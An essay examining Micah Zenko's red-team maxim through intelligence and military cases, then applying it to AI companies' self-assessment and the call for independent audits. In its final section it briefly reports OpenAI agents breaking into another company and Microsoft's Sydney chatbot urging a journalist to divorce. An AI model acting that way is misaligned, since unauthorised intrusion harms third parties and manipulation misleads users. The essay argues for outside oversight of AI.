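# "You cannot grade your own homework": Micah Zenko's red-team maxim and the self-assessment of AI companies

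## What does the maxim claim, and why did Zenko think it true?

A red team is a group that an institution assigns to challenge its plans, assumptions or defences from the point of view of an adversary or an outsider. The practice came out of military war-gaming and has since spread to intelligence agencies, government departments and companies. Micah Zenko wrote *Red Team* (2015), a general account of the practice, while he was a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He compares red teaming to the work of the devil's advocate, the Vatican official whose job was to discredit candidates for sainthood, and describes three techniques. In a simulation, the team plays out a plan against an opponent. In a vulnerability probe, it attacks the institution's own defences to see whether they hold. In an alternative analysis, separate analysts re-examine a judgement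 the institution has already reached.

Much of Zenko's evidence is testimony. In *Red Team Wisdom From Experts*, he recalls speaking with over two hundred people in the field, most of whom had never given an interview about their work. Such interviews are a good way to learn how red teams operate, but they are less useful for learning how often institutions manage well without one.

WAER's *Succeeding By 'Thinking Like The Enemy'* reprints the passage in which Zenko states the book's central theme, "you cannot grade your own homework". He asks the reader to imagine a teacher who lets a struggling pupil grade their own homework. At first this seems like a gift, since it guarantees full marks. The pupil excuses each mistake because the class never covered the material, the teacher explained it badly, or it's just this once. After a semester, the teacher sets and marks a final exam, and the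 pupil, now heading for a failing grade, discovers how much they never learned. Grading their own work inflated the pupil's marks and also hid the gaps in their knowledge while there was still time to fill them. An institution may face such a test at any time, from a competitor, an enemy or an accident.

### The CIA's interrogation programme

Zenko's first real case is the CIA's programme for detaining and interrogating terrorism suspects after September 11, 2001, which used methods that the agency called "enhanced interrogation techniques" and Zenko calls torture. He objects that the people judging whether the methods worked were the officers who had developed and managed the programme and contractors who stood to gain from its growth.

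The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) supports him. Committee staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA material and found that two contract psychologists had devised the interrogation techniques, personally used them on some of the most important detainees, judged whether some of those same detainees were fit to undergo more, and assessed the program's effectiveness. Neither had any experience as an interrogator. In 2005 the two formed a company for this work, and the contractors received $81 million before the contract ended in 2009.

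Several people asked for a better evaluation. In May 2004 the CIA's inspector general recommended that the agency study the techniques' effectiveness within 90 days. The agency gave the job to two senior officers from outside its Counterterrorism Center, the unit in charge. They relied on briefings from the center's staff and nine documents, including an article by the contractors, and reported success. The inspector general replied that this was not the independent review he had recommended. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security advisor, had also asked for a study, but the agency wrote in a December 2004 memorandum prepared for her that "there is no way to conduct such a study".

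In 2005 the CIA did ask a panel of two people it did not employ to assess its interrogation programme. One called the programme a great success, though he admitted that he had neither the background nor the expertise to judge such techniques. The other concluded that there was "no objective way to answer the question of efficacy".

This panel is a partial exception to Zenko's statement that senior CIA officials never ordered the equivalent of an alternative analysis. They did order a review, but the panel depended on the programme's staff for its facts and was far from the informed and empowered team he has in mind. Zenko quotes a sentence saying that one reviewer lacked the expertise and the other lacked the information, and he presents it as the agency's own acknowledgement. The sentence is the Senate committee's. However, the CIA (2014) reproduced the committee's conclusion and agreed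 with it "in full" in a response that it wrote in June 2013 and released eighteen months later, so the misattribution does not weaken Zenko's argument. The agency also admitted that it had allowed a conflict of interest and that officers had judged the techniques by their own "before and after" impressions of a detainee.

Zenko says a proper red team would have done better, but nobody convened one, so the case can't confirm this. The CIA lists real obstacles to evaluating the techniques: detainees differed, interrogators used the techniques in combination, and there was no practical way to set up a control group. A red team would have lacked a control group too, however independent it was. The second outside reviewer ran into the same problem, since nobody can know what a detainee would have told a gentler interrogator.

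It would have helped with a more basic question. According to the committee, none of the reviews had tried to check whether the intelligence that the CIA credited to the techniques came from detainees during or after their use, or whether the government already had it from elsewhere. When the committee's staff checked twenty of the agency's most prominent examples, they found all twenty wrong in fundamental respects. The CIA rejects this and says that eleven were accurate throughout, eight contained errors that it thought isolated or too minor to change the overall point, and it had mischaracterised one. *Minority Views*, by Chambliss, Burr and four other senators on the committee, also disagrees with the study. The outside review did not settle the argument, but it did lead the two sides to argue from documents rather than impressions.

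Many people inside the CIA saw its faults. The committee found that interrogators, analysts and medical staff had questioned the techniques, that managers regularly overrode them, and that supervisors at times told officers not to put their concerns in writing. A senior interrogator told the inspector general that the quarrels took place over the phone, while the cables made things look "all rosy". The CIA denies that it marginalised its critics and describes a vibrant internal debate. If the committee is right, the agency had much of the knowledge it needed, but that knowledge never made it into the agency's assessment of itself.

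### Two kinds of bias, and a missing third cause

Zenko does not put such failures down to stupidity. He blames two pressures which, he thinks, act on everybody.

One is cognitive bias. His examples are mirror imaging (assuming that an opponent thinks as you do), anchoring (staying too close to the first estimate you hear) and confirmation bias (noticing the evidence that fits and ignoring the rest). All of them make it hard to evaluate your own judgements, because you check them with the same faculty that made the mistake. He cites the psychologist David Dunning, who found that the people who do worst on a quiz also misjudge their own scores the most.

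Psychologists call this pattern the Dunning-Kruger effect, and they have argued about it for two decades. Dunning explains it as a "dual burden", meaning that the knowledge people lack when they get an answer wrong is the same knowledge they would need to notice the mistake. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, accept the pattern but reject this explanation, and think that regression to the mean produces nearly all of it. If scores and self-ratings are both measured in standard deviations from the average, and the correlation between them is $r$, then on a straight-line fit people with score $x$ will on average give a self-rating of $rx$, an error of $(r-1)x$. With $r = 0.3$, people two standard deviations below average place themselves only 0.6 below, and so overrate themselves by 1.4. People two standard deviations above average underrate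 themselves by just as much. The pattern appears in this example because everyone is bad at guessing their own score, without low scorers having any special blindness to their incompetence.

In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, Dunning (2022) points to studies designed to avoid this problem. One grouped economics students by their earlier grades instead of by the exam whose results they were predicting, and the effect shrank but remained. In a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, 36 failed, and only three of them knew it before they saw themselves on video. Dunning adds that the misjudgements are real whatever causes them. McIntosh and Della Sala reply that, in the best modelling evidence on Dunning's side, differences in self-insight account for only a small fraction of the pattern.

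The dispute is still open. *Skill and self-knowledge*, a test published in 2022, found that poor performers were less confident than good ones and rejected the dual burden. A more recent study, reported in the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*, also attributes the effect to flawed statistics. In defence of the effect, *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) traces one well-known "artefact" result to how the experimenters recoded their subjects' answers, and Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, found that the weakest of 383 students were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers.

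Zenko's argument depends little on this dispute. His one sentence about quizzes describes the pattern, which both camps accept, and McIntosh and Della Sala themselves write that people in general are bad at rating themselves on simple scales. That is enough to make self-ratings a poor guide. But if the statistical account is right, the pattern gives no reason to expect those ratings to be too generous, because noise lowers strong performers' self-ratings as readily as it raises weak performers' ratings. An agency also differs from a student taking a quiz because it has thousands of staff, some of whom can correct the others. If institutions overrate themselves, the cause has to lie mostly in how they are organised.

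Organisational bias, the other pressure Zenko describes, matters more here. It is the narrowing of judgement that comes from absorbing an institution's habits and its leaders' preferences. Zenko takes the idea from the economist Thorstein Veblen, who wrote over a century ago that "a habitual line of action constitutes a habitual line of thought". People's daily work shapes what they find easy to think and, in time, their standard for good work. Zenko likens this to "going native", and expects it to be worst in jobs that demand deep immersion in narrow technical or classified knowledge and in places with a rigid hierarchy, such as the military. In a hierarchy, bad news also has to be passed up by people who would rather not report it. Zenko opens a chapter with General Martin Dempsey's recollection that, on his promotion to four stars, a fellow general whispered to him that from then on "no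 one will ever tell you the truth again".

This is thin evidence, consisting of a quotation from Veblen and an appeal to what any honest employee should recognise. But it fits the CIA case, where people had doubts and voiced them only by phone.

But neither pressure covers the most striking fact in that case, the $81 million. Cognitive and organisational bias both describe people who sincerely get things wrong, whereas a contractor with a stake in the answer may see the truth and report something else. Zenko mentions the contractors' financial interest but leaves interest out of his list of causes. He is clearer in *The CIA's Torture Report Response*, where he concludes that people with an institutional interest in a covert programme should not also be its analysts, and applies this to the CIA's drone strikes as well. The distinction matters because training may reduce bias but won't do much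 about a motive to misreport.

### Three readings

"You cannot grade your own homework" can mean at least three things. It might mean that self-assessment is always wrong. It might mean that self-assessment misses the most important errors, however well it catches small ones. Or it might mean that an institution's good opinion of itself gives outsiders little reason for confidence, even when that opinion is right.

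The passage supports the claim that leaders may know a great deal about their institution and still miss the problem that will ruin it. Zenko writes that "an astonishing number" of senior leaders are "systemically incapable" of identifying their organisation's most glaring and dangerous shortcomings, and that the two pressures "generally prevent" institutions from hearing bad news. Only the word "cannot" favours the stronger claim that self-assessment is always wrong, since "an astonishing number" and "generally" both allow exceptions.

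Zenko doesn't spell out the point about trust in the book, probably because he is writing for leaders who want to do better, not for outsiders wondering whether to believe them, but his analogy implies it. A self-awarded A is evidence of good work only if good work is more likely than bad work to get one. Zenko's pupil gets full marks every time, so the A is no evidence of good work, even when the pupil deserved it. Zenko comes close to saying this in his comment on the CIA's response. The agency had admitted that it lacked the means to evaluate the programme, so he asks on what basis its officials had ever called it successful, a question that would apply even if the programme had worked.

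Each reading calls for different evidence. A single accurate self-assessment refutes the claim that self-assessments are always wrong. Supporting the claim about missed errors requires cases in which insiders overlooked a serious fault and someone else found it. The claim about trust depends on incentives and access, and could hold even if every self-assessment were correct.

Ten years later, Zenko made the claim a little more softly. In *Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming*, Zenko (2025) writes that internal reviews often create only an "illusion of careful vetting", which makes authentic self-assessment "nearly impossible". The causes he gives have also changed and now include savvy advocates who game the process, which adds the motive missing from his earlier list. By then he was a partner at McChrystal Group, a consultancy where he applied red-team methods with clients,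 so he had an interest in the conclusion.

Zenko does not claim to have coined the phrase, and its history before 2015 is unclear. Anyone who has been to school could make the comparison, so a later speaker who uses it may not have read the book.

### What Zenko wants instead

The book's remedy is a red team that follows six "best practices". Their wording here is from ASIS's *Book Review* (2020), and most of the explanations are from *Red Team* (Begley, 2016), a review by an Australian air force officer.

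1. "The boss must buy in." Without support from the leadership the exercise is futile.
2. "Outside and objective, while inside and aware." The team stands apart from the institution but knows it well and has some sympathy for it.
3. "Fearless skeptics with finesse." Its members think differently from their hosts and can still present a finding so that people listen.
4. "Have a big bag of tricks", because a red team must not become predictable.
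5. "Be willing to hear bad news and act on it."
6. "Red team just enough, but no more." The exercise is stressful, and too much of it disrupts the work.

Zenko also lists five worst practices. Leaders go wrong when they appoint a colleague to play devil's advocate for the occasion, let freelance red teams set their own scope without the institution's endorsement, or punish a red team for unwelcome findings. They also go wrong when they treat a red team's findings as policy instead of using them to inform policy, or when they let the team make the decision itself.

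Zenko's red team reports to the leaders who commissioned it, and they are free not to act on its findings. A regulator, by contrast, can compel an institution to change. An auditor checks an institution's claims and reports to people who need to rely on them, which is roughly what some critics now want for AI companies. A red team suits an institution that wants to catch the errors it has missed, but it gives outsiders no new reason to trust the institution unless somebody shows them the findings.

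The remedy also depends heavily on the boss wanting it, and Zenko describes the boss as unable to see the problem. Six months after publication, he had found little sign that leaders wanted the exercise. In *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners*, Zenko reports that executives and commanders tend to believe they already know what goes on in their own organisation, and that they will pay for close study of their competitors but often not of themselves. After every talk he gave, junior staff told him they wished they could red-team their institutions, but when he followed up, they had nothing to report.

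## Do the military, intelligence and corporate cases support it?

The best-known case in Zenko's book begins with a commander who wanted a red team and chose a difficult man to lead it.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the US Joint Forces Command (JFCOM), which developed ways for the American services to fight together, ran a war game called Millennium Challenge 2002. Congress had ordered the game, which cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members, some in computer simulations and some in the field. A blue team of 350 played the American forces of 2007, and a red team of 90 played a hostile state in the Gulf. General Buck Kernan, JFCOM's commander, picked the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper to lead the red team. Kernan told reporters that he had wanted Van Riper because he was controversial, according to the transcript in U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen.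 Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002).

JFCOM was marking its own work. It had developed the main idea under test, a theory of quick victory through better information called "rapid decisive operations", and it also designed the game, directed the referees and wrote the report. Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) quotes JFCOM's plan for analysing the results, which defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept and did not list rejection as a possible result.

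Van Riper also had a grievance from a game the year before. In *Millennium Challenge*, an article adapted from the book, Zenko (2015) recounts that the referees told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. JFCOM then reported to Congress that the game had corroborated its ideas. When Van Riper complained, he was promised free play next time, and on the eve of the 2002 game Kernan said publicly that the red team could win.

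Blue sent an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender, so Van Riper struck first. He fired missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. Zenko counts 19 ships sunk in five or ten minutes, including the aircraft carrier, while Just Security gives 16. The referees allowed only four losses, none of them a major warship, and Van Riper writes that they got this figure by working out how many ships Blue needed to continue.

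There were decent reasons for continuing the exercise. General Peter Pace, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the fleet would sit idle for thirteen days if it stayed sunk, whereas refloating it would allow thirteen more days of experiment. *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), which quotes him and is otherwise critical of JFCOM, agrees. Kernan added that he had the transport aircraft for the live landings for only 36 hours, and the real troops could not wait for a simulated navy to recover.

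Kernan also thought the attack had succeeded for artificial reasons. The live ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the software moved their simulated counterparts to match, which put a fleet that would normally fight from over the horizon in view of the shore. The software for the ships' defences began attacking civilian traffic, so the staff switched that part off. Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a sceptical account on a naval blog, concludes that Van Riper had no basis for claiming a victory. It also cites a naval analyst's claim that Van Riper's small boats would probably have sunk under the weight of their missiles. But its author admits that he can't reconcile the competing versions, and that JFCOM's 752-page final report never gives the software faults as the cause of the loss.

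Van Riper's report deals with one such fault. Blue's simulated defences had been unable to shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, so a retired naval officer rescored the attack without any of those hits, which saved one cruiser. This check is useful, but it corrects only for the air-launched missiles, not for the fleet's position. Blue also had an unrealistic advantage, because it shot down ballistic missiles with interceptors that the navy did not expect to have until 2008.

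The sinking is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a real fleet. The war with Iran that began in February 2026 offers a rough comparison. In June 2026, James Jackson reported in CIMSEC's *Iran War Series* that American ships had intercepted nearly all the coastal missiles, drones and boat swarms Iran sent at them. Yet the Strait of Hormuz was still closed, because most of Iran's dispersed launchers and fast boats had survived. The interception rate casts doubt on Van Riper's tally, but the closure lends some support to his broader warning about cheap weapons, although ships and missiles have both changed a great deal in 24 years.

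What happened after the restart is much harder to defend. From July 29 the exercise director gave orders to the red team through Van Riper's chief of staff. The red team was not allowed to fire on the transport aircraft or use its chemical weapons, and it had to leave air defences where Blue could destroy them. When Blue could not gather enough force to take four islands, the referees told the red team to script a surrender on two of them. Van Riper stepped down as commander six days into the game.

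Kernan denied that anyone had settled the result in advance, but JFCOM's own final report contradicts him. It states that the organisers constrained the red team "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this "ensured a blue team operational victory". JFCOM did eventually give an honest account of its own game, but outsiders could not read it for eight years, until 2010. Van Riper's report took longer to come out. National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) records that a researcher asked for it in 2013 and waited eleven years for a partial release.

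Zenko is a little unfair to JFCOM when he writes that officials insisted afterwards that the game had validated every major concept. At the September briefing, Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and he said of another, "effects-based operations", that "it ain't ready yet". Still, when a reporter asked what the loss of the fleet had taught him about the concepts, he talked mainly about the software.

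Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, who commanded Blue, probably learned the most. He told Zenko that the red team had "sunk my damn navy", and he estimates that he later set up at least 20 red teams of his own. The case supports the claim that insiders miss serious errors, since Van Riper surprised people who had spent two years preparing. It supports the claim about trust even better. The referees had made sure Blue would win, so anyone who heard only that Blue had won would have learned nothing about whether the concepts worked.

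### Team B

In 1976 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, believed that American intelligence was underestimating the Soviet Union's nuclear build-up. George Bush, then director of the CIA, agreed to let outside experts examine the same data as the government's analysts. Two groups of experts studied technical questions, and a third, led by Richard Pipes of Harvard, studied Soviet objectives. The name "Team B" usually refers to the third group, which concluded that the Soviet Union was building its forces to fight and win a nuclear war.

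In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence considered outside review a legitimate idea. But it found that the organisers had drawn Pipes's group from one segment of opinion, so that "the outcome of the exercise was predetermined". The intelligence agencies had made things worse by sending relatively junior specialists to debate famous men.

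Three senators on the committee added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a team assigned to challenge the official view should naturally consist of people who doubt it. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had refused to say which side was right, even though accuracy matters most in judging an estimate.

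Wallop's objection is a good one, and Soviet archives have since made it possible to check part of the answer. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) compares American estimates of missile accuracy with Soviet records. Accuracy is usually measured as the radius of the circle in which half the warheads would land, so a smaller radius means a more dangerous missile. Before Team B, American analysts thought the first Soviet missiles with several independently targeted warheads could do no better than 470 metres, but after Team B challenged this, they generally assumed about 400. The Soviet figure was between 650 and 700. The analysts had already overestimated the missiles' accuracy by about 200 metres, and Team B helped push the error to between 250 and 300.

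This revision alone changed little. But analysts also overrated the next Soviet missiles, and by the early 1980s they believed that the Soviet Union could destroy most of America's land-based missiles in a first strike. Podvig calculates that it barely reached that capability in 1991. This is awkward for advocates of outside review, because accuracy is a technical question and the Senate committee had praised the technical exchanges as the most rewarding part of the exercise. Both sides may have found the discussion useful even though the estimate got worse.

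Team B were reacting to a real failure. Wallop pointed out that the official estimates had first said the Soviet Union would not try to match America's number of missiles, and then that it was unlikely to exceed that number substantially. Arms Control Wonk (2012) places Team B between a decade of estimates that were too low and a decade of estimates that were too high. National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still credits the team with exposing mirror imaging, one of the biases on Zenko's list. I think both assessments can be true, because the outsiders spotted a bias and then overcorrected for it. The CIA had assessed its own work badly, but the outsiders who reassessed it already knew what conclusion they wanted to reach.

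### Al-Shifa and Abbottabad

On August 20, 1998, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the United States fired cruise missiles at al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. Relying heavily on a soil sample, officials believed the factory had links to Osama bin Laden and to production of VX, a nerve agent. According to Begley's summary of Zenko's account, nobody had carried out an independent review, and the factory neither belonged to bin Laden nor made VX.

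The 9/11 Commission was more careful in its 2004 report. It recorded that Clinton and his senior advisers still defended their judgement and pointed to the soil sample, but that no independent evidence had emerged to corroborate it. The case shows a weak self-assessment, but as with the CIA's interrogation programme, there was no red team, so it cannot show that one would have done better. At most, one can say that a factory's ownership is the kind of fact a sceptical reviewer would have checked.

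In the search for bin Laden, by contrast, the government did ask for a second opinion. By 2011 the CIA had traced a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and had to judge whether bin Laden lived there. In *The Finish* (2012), a history of the operation, the journalist Mark Bowden reports that the CIA officer leading the analysis put the probability at 95 percent. A red team organised by Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, went as low as 40 percent. Leiter told President Obama that even 40 percent was far better than anything they had had in ten years. Obama decided the odds were about fifty-fifty and ordered the raid, which killed bin Laden on May 2.

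Begley calls these red-team estimates effective and says they informed the decision. They may well have, but they did not reverse it, and the insiders turned out to be closer to the truth. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The CIA officer scores $(1-0.95)^2 = 0.0025$ and the most doubtful red-teamer scores $(1-0.40)^2 = 0.36$. If the compound had been empty, they would have scored about 0.90 and 0.16, and people would now say that an overconfident agency had ignored its red team.

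One forecast is too little evidence to tell who had the better judgement, but it disproves the claim that insiders are always wrong. The red team was useful because it showed the president, before he sent helicopters into another country, that capable people could read the same evidence and be much less sure.

### The FAA and the private sector

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up its red team after the Lockerbie airliner bombing of 1988. The team tried to get weapons and fake bombs past airport security. Bogdan Dzakovic, who had led the team, told the 9/11 Commission in 2003 that it had succeeded up to 90 percent of the time. In response to his whistleblower complaint, the US Office of Special Counsel reported the same year that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team and endangered the public.

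Begley writes that Zenko goes further and treats the FAA's neglect of the team's recommendations about Boston's Logan airport as one reason the World Trade Center attacks succeeded. This is harder to establish, because the 9/11 Commission found that the rules at the time let passengers carry knives with blades under four inches. Screeners who followed those rules perfectly could still have let armed hijackers through. Better screening might have deterred the plotters or caught some of them, but nobody can be confident that it would have.

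The FAA case is also evidence against part of the maxim. The red team belonged to the FAA, so the agency had in effect graded its own homework, and harshly, but it then failed to act on the findings. The CIA seems to have ignored the doubters inside its interrogation programme in the same way. A leader who ignores bad news from an internal team may also ignore it from an external one, unless the external team can publish its findings or force a change.

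Zenko quotes Dzakovic as having learned on the job that a little surveillance is enough to work out how to beat "every single defensive system". If so, you learn almost nothing from the fact that a red team got in, just as the teacher learned nothing from the automatic full marks of Zenko's pupil. You need to know how often the team got in and how hard it had to work. The 90 percent figure is informative because it measures how often, although it is an upper limit and comes from the man who ran the tests.

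Companies use the same methods. In a business war game, managers play their competitors and try to beat the firm's own plan. In a penetration test, a firm pays specialists to break into its computers or buildings. Zenko also describes the hacking of a device that Verizon, the American phone company, sold to improve reception at home. In 2013 researchers at the security firm iSEC Partners showed that they could use it to intercept nearby customers' calls and messages. They had already reported the flaw to Verizon, which had issued a fix. The outsiders clearly succeeded, but they had chosen the target themselves, which makes this an odd example for Zenko, who warns against freelance red teams.

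War games are much harder to judge. If a firm changes its plan after one, it never learns how competitors would have responded to the original. Outsiders rarely hear about the results because, as Zenko notes, confidentiality agreements keep most of this work private. Public accounts of success tend to come from people who sell war games or managers who bought them.

Begley takes from Zenko's corporate chapter that some executives who hire a red team want a better strategy, while others want insurance, so that if the strategy fails they can say outsiders examined it. An executive who has already made the decision can get this protection without intending to change anything, through an exercise that looks the same from outside the firm as a sincere one. Such an executive will naturally prefer a red team that does not look too hard.

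### Picking cases with hindsight

Zenko chose his cases knowing how they had turned out. Most are famous failures, and it is easy to find somebody in a failure who approved their own plan. Suppose that 1,000 institutions review their own plans and 950 of them get it right. Anyone who studied only the 50 failures would find self-assessment in every one, and would miss that the 950 successes had used it too. Learning whether red teams help would require comparing the failure rates of similar institutions with and without them. Nobody appears to have made that comparison, or to have counted how often red teams raised false alarms or missed the problem.

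The cases suggest that red teams do best when the result is easy to check, such as whether a fake bomb gets through. Team B's view of Soviet intentions could not be checked this way, and it replaced one contestable view with another. After his book came out, Zenko found a similar pattern among leaders, who let red teams examine their operations but resist when the teams question the assumptions behind them. He thinks leaders most need help with those assumptions, but that is also where the value of the help is hardest to show.

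Zenko concedes that the problems with Millennium Challenge were inevitable, given what Congress had demanded and how unclear the lines of authority were. He also criticises the popular version of the story for relying on Van Riper, who distrusted JFCOM's concepts before the game started and set out to discredit them. He opens his chapter on best practices with the warning that "The Titanic was built with best practices," which he quotes from Gregory Fontenot, who ran the US Army's red-team school.

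Controlled experiments avoid the problem of hindsight, though they test simpler things than a red team. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who really disagreed led their groups to produce more and better ideas than people playing devil's advocate did. The second result supports Zenko's low opinion of the colleague who plays devil's advocate for an afternoon.

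These experiments involved short tasks, often with students, and nobody's career depended on the answer. They provide little evidence about a permanent team inside an army or a company, where critics must keep working with the people they criticised. But one result resembles what Zenko describes in institutions. In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan gave groups of business students a management case. The groups with built-in disagreement produced better recommendations than those that simply sought consensus, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to work together again.

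## How is the argument used against AI companies, and does their record bear it out?

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly test their own models for danger, decide whether the results allow a release, and write the public account of both. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has attacked this arrangement since 2023. In May of that year he testified to a US Senate subcommittee beside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Marcus said that the big companies' plan "boils down to 'trust us'", and that OpenAI had endorsed independent audits but, to his knowledge, had undergone none.

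A month later, in *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) proposed an alternative modelled on drug approval. Before releasing a system on a large scale, a company would have to present a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. Outside experts would evaluate it and could ask for more data or further safeguards. Small releases for research would need little more than registration. This goes further than Zenko's red team, which answers to the boss, because the company would have to satisfy the outside experts.

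Independent oversight is also a main theme of Marcus's book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024). His essay on how he came to write it, *We can't trust the fox to guard the henhouse*, mentions neither homework nor Zenko. The fox proverb implies knowing wrongdoing, while Zenko's maxim can also apply to people who sincerely believe their answers are right.

Most of Marcus's case is about money. In the interview *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024), he compared two Microsoft chatbots. When Tay began repeating Nazi slogans in 2016, Microsoft took it down within hours. When Sydney told a New York Times journalist that it loved him and he should get a divorce, Microsoft patched it and kept it running. Marcus thinks the prospect of huge profits explains the different response. But he called this only half the explanation, the other half being that the companies have no idea how to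 fix the problems.

Marcus returned to the subject on August 31, 2026, in a PBS interview produced by Brangham and Norris, after news that OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into another company. He accused OpenAI of arrogance, saying it had persuaded itself that it knew everything and had neglected monitoring that any security firm would consider basic. He was describing something much closer to Zenko's organisational bias than to greed. Marcus asked for industry standards that change with the technology, and for criminal liability when a company ignores them and causes harm. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), he added that liability cannot replace regulation.

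The president, by contrast, endorsed self-regulation on September 29 after a lunch with technology executives (Stanciuc, 2026, *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI*). He and the executives also signed a safety pledge, which *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes as nonbinding. Marcus responded in an interview the same day that self-regulation was "not enough" (PBS News, 2026, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*). A week later, he told Fox Business that the White House's safety frameworks were also insufficient (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

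Marcus also told Hendrix in 2024 that AI systems "just don't reason very well", which now looks wrong. His case for outside review does not depend on that claim, and it gets stronger as systems become more capable.

### Who talks about homework

Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024 and then founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, summed up the institute's idea as a ban on companies grading their own homework. Brundage himself writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that companies should not "check their own homework" on safety and security, whether AI is a normal technology or an unusually dangerous one. The Decoder quotes him as saying he learned at OpenAI that companies are working out the norms for themselves, and that nobody is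 forcing them to involve outsiders.

Steven Adler spent four years at OpenAI and led teams that tested models for dangerous capabilities, according to his Roots of Progress profile, *Steven Adler*. He too has said that AI companies should not grade their own homework. He is also one of many co-authors of Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for audits because outsiders "lack reliable ways to judge" whether the companies' safety claims are accurate.

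Freedman and Hadfield (2026) give the fullest version of the argument in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*. They point out that the same companies build the models, evaluate them, decide which failures matter and choose what to tell the public. An aircraft maker does not decide alone whether its plane is fit to fly, and a listed company does not audit its own accounts. Their remedy is a bill in Congress that would license private organisations to do the checking.

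All four have a stake in the remedy. Brundage runs an institute that promotes audits, and Adler helped write its main paper. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, an organisation that supports outside verification, and Gillian Hadfield had proposed licensed private regulators in earlier academic work. Their stakes are much smaller than those of a company selling a model. Having a stake doesn't make them wrong, but by their own reasoning it is a bad idea to rely on their word alone.

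Critics mainly accuse AI companies of letting commercial interest bend their judgement, a cause Zenko left off his list in 2015. A company that merely has blind spots will sometimes release an unsafe model and sometimes hold back a safe one, whereas a company swayed by its interests will make most of its mistakes by releasing models it should have held back.

### Commitments that gave way

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major American AI companies promised governments that they would adopt and follow safety frameworks. A framework lists levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards the company must have in place before a model reaches them. Gallagher describes what happened next in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, using the records of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to these policies.

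The clearest case is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2025 it published a rule against deploying any model with a dishonesty rate above 50 percent on the MASK honesty test. One week later it released a coding model with a rate of 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Under its framework, this rating appeared to require safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI announced in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also act on their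 own over long periods. OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure that ability, yet it gave itself the benefit of the doubt. Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both read the framework and found no ambiguity.

Google's case is less clear. It had promised to run new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. That same month it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations covered it, and later said that it had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Based on the timing, the Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

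Each company settled a doubtful question in favour of release, as we would expect if commercial interest swayed its judgement. But the group that reported these cases was looking for broken promises, and would have had little reason to write about a company that quietly postponed a model after a bad test result. The cases therefore show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if a model reached certain capabilities before the matching safeguards were ready. In February 2026 it openly dropped that promise. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient.

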